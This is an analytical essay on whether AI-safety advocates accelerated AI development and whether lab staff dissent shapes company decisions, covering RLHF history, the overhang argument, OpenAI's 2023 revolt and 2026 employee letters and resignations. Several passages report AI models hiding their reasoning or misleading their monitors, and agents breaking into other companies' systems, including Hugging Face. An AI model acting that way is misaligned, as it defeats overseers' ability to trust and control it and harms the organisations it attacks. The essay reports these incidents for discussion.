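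In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow. Hassabis later said he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but that it turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot.

Ngo's memories support much of this. He recalls that in 2018 and 2019 DeepMind's only work on language, as far as he knew, took place in game-like virtual worlds, and that the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. But Mallaby isn't always reliable about who wanted what. He lists Christiano among those who favoured scaling up GPT-2, but Christiano denies that he did.

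DeepMind would probably have changed course without Irving, because OpenAI made GPT-3 available in June 2020 and other companies could see how good it was. Irving had arrived only eight months earlier, so he may have sped DeepMind up by months rather than years. But he helped convince DeepMind that it was in a race, and a few months can matter in a race.

Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by trial and error in virtual worlds. If they were right, Irving may have made AI safer even while speeding it up. Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise AI, thinks this argument has held up well, partly because people can read today's models' chain of thought. Ngo doubts that the people who made the argument were sincere, since anyone afraid of trial-and-error learning should have been wary of RLHF, which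 uses it. This seems too harsh, because someone could reasonably worry less about a language model that got some extra training by trial and error than about an agent that learned everything that way.

Irving later left for the UK government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside labs both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he had hoped the first effect would be larger. He still thinks the arguments for such work are often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

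### The overhang argument

Some people worried about AI risk have argued that speeding up AI can make it safer. They worry about an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a developer could suddenly put to use. Suppose nobody builds large models for ten years while chips keep getting cheaper. The first company to try could then make huge advances before anyone else could react. Building larger models now would use up the overhang, so later progress would have to come in smaller steps.

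Christiano has argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realised their mistake. He would rather world-changing AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If the most anyone can spend is $100 billion, a company already spending $10 billion can scale up only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold possible from $1 billion. He guesses that reducing the overhang did more good than all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

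The argument makes more sense if time is worth more once models are powerful enough for researchers to study their dangers. Some invented dates show how this could work:

| | Models good enough to study the danger | Models that could take over | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early push | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Early push | 2026 | 2029 | 3 years |
| Early push that attracts much more investment | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |

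In the second row, the world has three fewer years in total but gains one year of the most useful time, which could be a good trade. In the third row, investors see the early success and pay for more chips, so the world loses four years and gains nothing.

Ngo thinks the third row is much closer to what happened. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also thinks the overhang argument can excuse almost any speed-up. Someone who wants better algorithms can say that a shortage of chips will hold AI back later, and someone who wants more investment can say that researchers will run out of easy discoveries. Others in the field have worked on getting US visas for AI researchers or considered starting a large European AI project. Once concerned people have found a reason to speed up every input, no input is left to slow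 progress later. Nobody can refute the argument, because its supporters can always imagine a world where things went worse.

Altman used the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have produced the jump in computing power that Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

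Several commenters thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. They said everyone agrees that work on capabilities makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but progress could still be slower at each level of ability because the world would have fewer chips by then. This could be true even if AI improves itself without new hardware, since it would have fewer chips to run on. Another commenter replied that AI may start to improve itself just as companies are building chips and data centres fastest, which would make the timing of the early push about as bad as possible. Even Marks, who defends the research on RLHF, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

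The argument can be right, but anyone who makes it should name the input that will stay scarce and explain why their own work won't make it more plentiful. OpenAI could perhaps have done this for chips in 2019, when few investors cared about language models, but it became much harder after ChatGPT.

### Whether safety research needed stronger models

Concerned people also say they couldn't study the safety of powerful AI without powerful AI. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to work on alignment directly. Ngo thinks it's absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor this way. He points out that researchers presented RLHF as a first step towards ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and he thinks they mostly haven't taken the next step.

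Marks disagrees with him about how science works. If researchers had tested debate before they understood RLHF, they couldn't have told whether any improvement came from debate or only from the human ratings behind it. He also thinks alignment research will inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. A speed-up alone therefore doesn't show that the research was a mistake, and he wants critics to weigh the speed-up against the benefits, such as models that could already cause a lot of damage but mostly don't.

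The benefits may be smaller than Marks thinks, because companies have their own reasons to fix faults that hurt sales. A commenter argued that if concerned people fix these faults early, dangerous models arrive sooner, and that researchers would do better to work on problems customers don't notice. Someone else replied that even if a company wants to fix a fault, the world may not be willing to wait until it succeeds, so an early start could still help.

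Marks gives a good reason to study capable models, but this doesn't mean that safety researchers had to build the most capable one. They could have learned a lot about RLHF from a model a year behind the best. Some dangers appear only in the newest models, but an outside researcher with access to such a model can study those dangers without making the next model stronger.

### Which contact carries the risk

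The risk of speeding up AI development is highest when concerned people join or found labs, because they then build the models themselves or bring knowledge from a rival lab. Investing in a lab carries less risk if other investors would have provided the money anyway, but it can still help the lab recruit. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates about AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

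Joint research varies in how much it might speed up AI development. Marks says that researchers who make a lab's commercial models behave better often do work that the company would otherwise give to someone who isn't motivated by safety, which may free that person to work on capabilities. He checks his own research by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to read it. If he would, he probably isn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. He admits that he has published less recently, partly because some of his work would also make competitors' models more valuable.

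Conversations also carry some risk of speeding up AI development, since Irving changed DeepMind partly with an argument. The risk comes mostly from telling a lab how to make AI more capable, or that a rival is ahead. Asking a lab how it would notice a model hiding its abilities helps it much less in building a more capable model.

Outsiders can also keep ideas to themselves. Early in 2023 a research group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, discussed how to make language models better at long tasks by giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts and software to work through. The group decided not to publish the ideas and went back to theory. According to Jan Kulveit, who works there, it got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, while publishing might have made its members richer and better known. Funders who worry about acceleration could reward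 such restraint, though they would need a way to check that a group had a good idea to withhold.

Formal evaluation and advice on safety policies carry little risk of speeding up AI development, because the people involved don't build the models. However, evaluators sometimes find ways to get better performance from a model, and they may later take a job at a rival lab. They can reduce the risk by reporting such methods only to the people responsible for safety, and their contracts could require a break before they join another developer.

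## Whether staff dissent changes company decisions

Employees who are worried about AI risk have some power over their lab because it would struggle to replace their skills. Their less worried colleagues have the same power and may want something different. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used that power to bring back a chief executive the board had just removed.

### The staff revolt of 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its board was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors behind the decision. Two others, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated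 him and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

At OpenAI, concerned people had the formal power to remove the head of the company, and the staff overruled them. This counts against the hope that employees will restrain a lab. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some probably signed the staff letter because their colleagues were signing it.

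The revolt doesn't show that the staff preferred speed to safety, though, since the board never put that choice to them and gave them almost no explanation. As Lazzaro (2024) recounts in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Toner later revealed that Altman hadn't told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, and accused him of giving it misleading information. By then Altman had been back for about six months, so even an employee who shared the board's worries about AI would have had little reason to take its side that weekend.

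### Why scarce researchers have bargaining power

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for people unhappy with an organisation: they can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). He argued that managers take complaints more seriously from people who could easily leave. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain first, but managers can ignore someone who would never leave. OpenAI's staff had an unusually strong position in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once and already had jobs available elsewhere.

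A smaller group can also win if what it wants is cheap. Suppose $n$ researchers object to a decision, each would leave with probability $p$ if the company went ahead, and each departure would cost the company $L$. If giving way would cost $K$, then a company that cared only about money would give way when

$$n\,p\,L > K.$$

If 20 researchers each have a 10% chance of leaving, and each departure would cost the company $50 million, the expected loss is $100 million. That's enough to stop a $25 million donation. It would take 1,000 such researchers to justify a delay that costs the company $5 billion.

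The real sums can be larger. Curi reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the researchers most in demand into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

### What researchers won at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development. Some of the company's researchers had openly criticised the group. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company had recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

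OpenAI disputes this explanation. A spokesperson said that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Both accounts could be partly true, because researchers are usually the first to see what the technology can do. People close to the companies also pointed out that executives had been responding to a political backlash against AI and to the year's safety incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, the companies had a selfish reason to support bills they could shape.

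Frustration in Washington with the companies' changes of position is useful evidence on whether staff dissent affects decisions. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source wants the researchers to have less influence and so has no obvious reason to flatter them, but might blame them for a change that executives wanted anyway. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

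The donation is probably the staff's clearest win, since the researchers had named what they objected to and Brockman then dropped it. But dropping it was a small concession by OpenAI's standards. Supporting a bill is a bigger one if the bill becomes law, though still far smaller than holding back a model. These cases show that staff can change what a lab does in politics, but they are much weaker evidence on whether staff could stop a training run.

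### A letter with more than 1,300 names

In July 2026, employees from several frontier labs made a more ambitious request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it came out. By September it had more than 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

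In an earlier online debate, a safety researcher at a lab said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees would publicly call for everyone, including their own company, to stop. The signers of the letter asked for less than that, so it doesn't prove him wrong, but it suggests that many more employees were willing to sign a statement of concern about the whole industry than people inside the labs might have guessed.

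Even if all 1,300 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of its workforce in November 2026, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter. Nolan also doesn't mention any threat to resign.

She suggests that growing concern among staff was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training over the summer, but the incidents with their models could explain the pauses on their own. In September, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after the letter. The company could say this was consistent with the letter, which asked for the means to slow the whole field down. That request was easier for executives to agree with than a demand that their own company stop.

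The title of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is very close to the letter's. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's second essay on the subject sets out five things he wants in AI legislation. Amodei may have adopted his employees' goal or only their wording. Anthropic's support for particular bills will be better evidence of which than the essays are, because the company can try to weaken a bill's terms.

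### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI from 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, writes that Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he resigned in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible.

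*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the first post had 169 million views within days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. The response from people still at Anthropic was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks also supported Coxon, and Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

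Employees at Anthropic can publicly say that their industry might kill everyone, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, will largely agree. This gives critics a lot of freedom to speak but leaves them little to tell the leadership that it doesn't already accept. paddo notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building, and concludes that the two sides had never disagreed about the facts.

Hirschman described a similar pattern in the US government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war became known as the in-house doubters. Their colleagues listened politely, knew in advance what they would say, and discounted it. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had heard both sides. Anthropic could end up treating its most worried staff this way. A good test would be whether their objections ever change a schedule, a budget or a decision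 to train a model.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. The timing makes this look like a concession, and the resignation may have hurried him, but he had also faced the July letter, the discovery that Claude models had broken into other companies' systems, and questions from Congress. Four days is also a short time to plan such a promise from scratch.

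### A split over unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November many employees at the two companies no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

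Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, perhaps selling products built on them for science or business, and still others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

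Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does little to stop a model that breaks out by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping it internal would also leave outsiders with less to examine, so employees who persuaded a company to do this might make it harder for outsiders to help them in the next dispute.

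Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company said staff had pushed it to do so. In early December, Mowshowitz was already calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so the dispute hadn't stopped OpenAI from releasing models. Astra may not be one of the models that worried the employees, though.

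Two dozen employees are too few to show what thousands of their colleagues think, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most. But politicians have noticed them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Casar as saying that Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly. If Congress calls them to testify, they could influence the companies through the law, even if their managers have stopped listening.

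### Whether to stay or quit

Shlegeris advises concerned people not to leave a company that has few safety staff, and the arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose each concerned employee has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular danger and getting the company to deal with it. With ten such employees, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If one leaves, the chance falls to about 61%. With 50 such employees, it is above 99% either way, so one departure hardly matters.

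Nigeria's railways gave Hirschman another reason to worry about people leaving. Service stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most, switched to lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, so losing those customers didn't force the managers to improve.

Fortune (2024) reports that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Leike, who left and joined Anthropic, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The departures evidently didn't deter investors, and they left fewer people at the company to object.

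But many of those who quit might reply that they had no influence to lose. If each person's chance of getting the company to act is 0.1% instead of 10%, ten employees together have only about a 1% chance, and losing one of them lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points. One participant in an online discussion of Shlegeris's argument thought that only one or two safety researchers had left a leading lab in protest at its policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a workable option. Others disputed the number, and one counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

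New York Magazine interviewed eight former lab employees in October. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), reports that they described leaders who listened carefully, promised change and then didn't act. Their reasons for leaving included military work and the belief that they could study unemployment better from outside. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in February, objected to its advertising plans (Tech Brew, 2026). A count of resignations therefore overstates how many people left because they feared a catastrophe.

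Unlike a passenger who switches to a better railway, someone who quits an AI lab still has to live with whatever it builds, so they have more reason to stay and try to influence it. Hirschman thought this argument was respectable but easy to abuse, because the worse an organisation behaves, the more its worried members can tell themselves that it needs them. An employee could guard against this by writing down, while still calm, which decisions would make them leave. They could also tell their manager, since the threat of leaving can't affect the company's decisions if the company doesn't know about it.

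People who leave can speak more freely, and some build something useful outside, such as AVERI, an independent auditing organisation set up by former employees. But how freely they can speak depends on what they have signed. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) says that Google DeepMind has staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising anything Google does. Someone who leaves under such a contract loses their influence inside the company and gains much less of a public voice.

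A coordinated resignation might do more. In another online debate, one participant argued that governments would be much more likely to act if all alignment researchers quit together and called the race insane, because the labs use their alignment work to justify carrying on. The lab researcher replied that companies could easily present other work as alignment. He said many people already train models to follow instructions or stop flattering users without thinking much about catastrophe, and most of them wouldn't quit. He did think a mass resignation would have some effect as a warning to the public.

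Employees may not keep their bargaining power for long, because it depends on being hard to replace and the labs are trying to automate their work. METR found in an 11-week investigation that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing the work, according to a summary by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In October Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, urged lab staff to reconsider their jobs and warned that they had less and less time to organise as a group. In the bargaining example, if AI systems can do four-fifths of what a lost researcher did, the cost of a departure might fall from $50 million to $10 million, and the 20 researchers could then no longer stop even the $25 million donation.

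### Friendly contact and public pressure

Wiblin argued for public pressure in a podcast essay that 80,000 Hours (2026) published on 3 November. He wants employees to object loudly and clearly and sometimes quit in public, while journalists, experts and campaigners expose what the companies do wrong. He expects this to work because many employees want to do the right thing, and because companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains.

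His main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly promoting. The draft would let the federal government halt training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. An order would last 45 days, after which the government would have to prove its case again. States would also lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

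The draft leaked, and critics attacked it online. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. But as Wiblin understood it, the company was offering only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency off-switches, and states still wouldn't be able to halt a model themselves. So public anger led Anthropic to offer concessions within weeks, but not to change its position on the most important power.

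Because Anthropic had promoted the draft privately, most of its employees would have found it hard to object before the leak. Once the draft was public, worried employees could discuss it with colleagues without revealing a secret, and Wiblin urged them to do so. Public pressure can therefore make it easier for sympathetic employees to object.

Public dissent can also weaken the position of safety staff. The lab researcher who doubted that 50 colleagues would speak out prefers to argue on internal channels, where the people he wants to persuade will see it. He worries that if safety researchers cause bad publicity, senior managers will see them all as troublemakers and stop listening when it matters. He thought this had already happened to some extent after the departures from OpenAI and the attempt to remove Altman. Companies can also withdraw permission to give interviews, which gives employees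 who want to keep speaking publicly a reason to keep their criticism mild.

A former OpenAI employee replied that he used to favor quiet influence but had changed his mind. He now thinks most people at such companies watch what everyone else is willing to say, so quiet influence does little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against speaking up. At OpenAI he was afraid of angering people enough to get fired, even during a period when he hardly cared whether he stayed. He suggested looking for things to say that would make the company look plainly unjust if it fired someone over them.

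*Pacing the Frontier* and the public support for Coxon fit his view better, because each person who spoke made it less risky for the next to do so. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers weeks later fits the other view, whatever the real reason for it. The two views also partly concern different decisions. A manager who trusts a colleague may take their advice on a training method, and publicity would add little. Quiet advice is much less likely to change the company's position on a law that could cost it billions.

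Comparing many cases would give better evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) examined six publicly named whistleblowers. It found that they tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. These cases may overstate the effect of dissent, because people whose complaints led nowhere are less likely to become known, and "some change" can be small. In one case, Google executives blocked a researcher's paper and pushed her out, and the dispute later contributed to the creation of a responsible AI unit.

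The effect of staff dissent also depends on timing. In 2024, when OpenAI employees warned about risks that hadn't yet materialised, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the harms from language models so far as "funnier than they have been terrifying". Two years later, Coxon's readers had just learned that AI agents had broken into real companies. Dissent in 2026 drew part of its force from events that neither friendly contact nor campaigners had caused.

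Friendly contact and public pressure are most likely to interfere with each other when the same people do both. If a campaigner publishes what an engineer said in private, the engineer will stop talking to them, and so may everyone who hears about it. An outside evaluator who joins a campaign against a lab may lose access to its models. Campaigners can avoid much of this by relying on public documents and on people who have decided to go public, while those with private access keep to the terms of that access. Each group would still benefit from the other, since a manager has more reason to listen to a polite colleague when the alternative is more bad press.

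### Where the dissenters' concern came from

If contact with concerned outsiders helped produce this dissent, it should get some credit for what the dissent achieved. The best evidence comes from two of Coxon's supporters, Marks and Hubinger. Marks had already credited conversations at Constellation with shaping his views, and Hubinger was a concerned outsider himself when he worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. This doesn't show that contact made either man speak out in September, but both had learned about the danger partly among people who worried about it, and later used their positions at a lab to confirm it in public.

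For most of the others, the evidence is weaker or suggests another cause. 不懂经 reports that the eight former employees knew about the risks before they joined, and that some joined because of them. They changed their minds about how far to trust their leaders. They might have learned about the risks from friends in the field, from a book or at university. Coxon said his job had at first felt like any other mathematical research, and that he became frightened when he saw what the next models should be able to do. Zarkesh had most of his conversations with outsiders after he left.

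Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, gives an explanation that doesn't involve contact. IBTimes UK reports his impression that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June, as internal tests revealed more capable and more persistent models. If he's right, the test results changed many employees' minds. Contact could still have helped some of them recognise what the results meant, but so could ordinary technical judgement.

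A survey could fairly easily test whether contact leads staff to dissent. It would ask the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* when they first became worried, what worried them and whom they had talked to before signing. It would also need to put the same questions to colleagues who didn't sign. People's memories would be unreliable, and those who seek out worried friends may have been worried already. But if most signatories had hardly met anyone in AI safety, then contact contributed little to the largest act of dissent so far.
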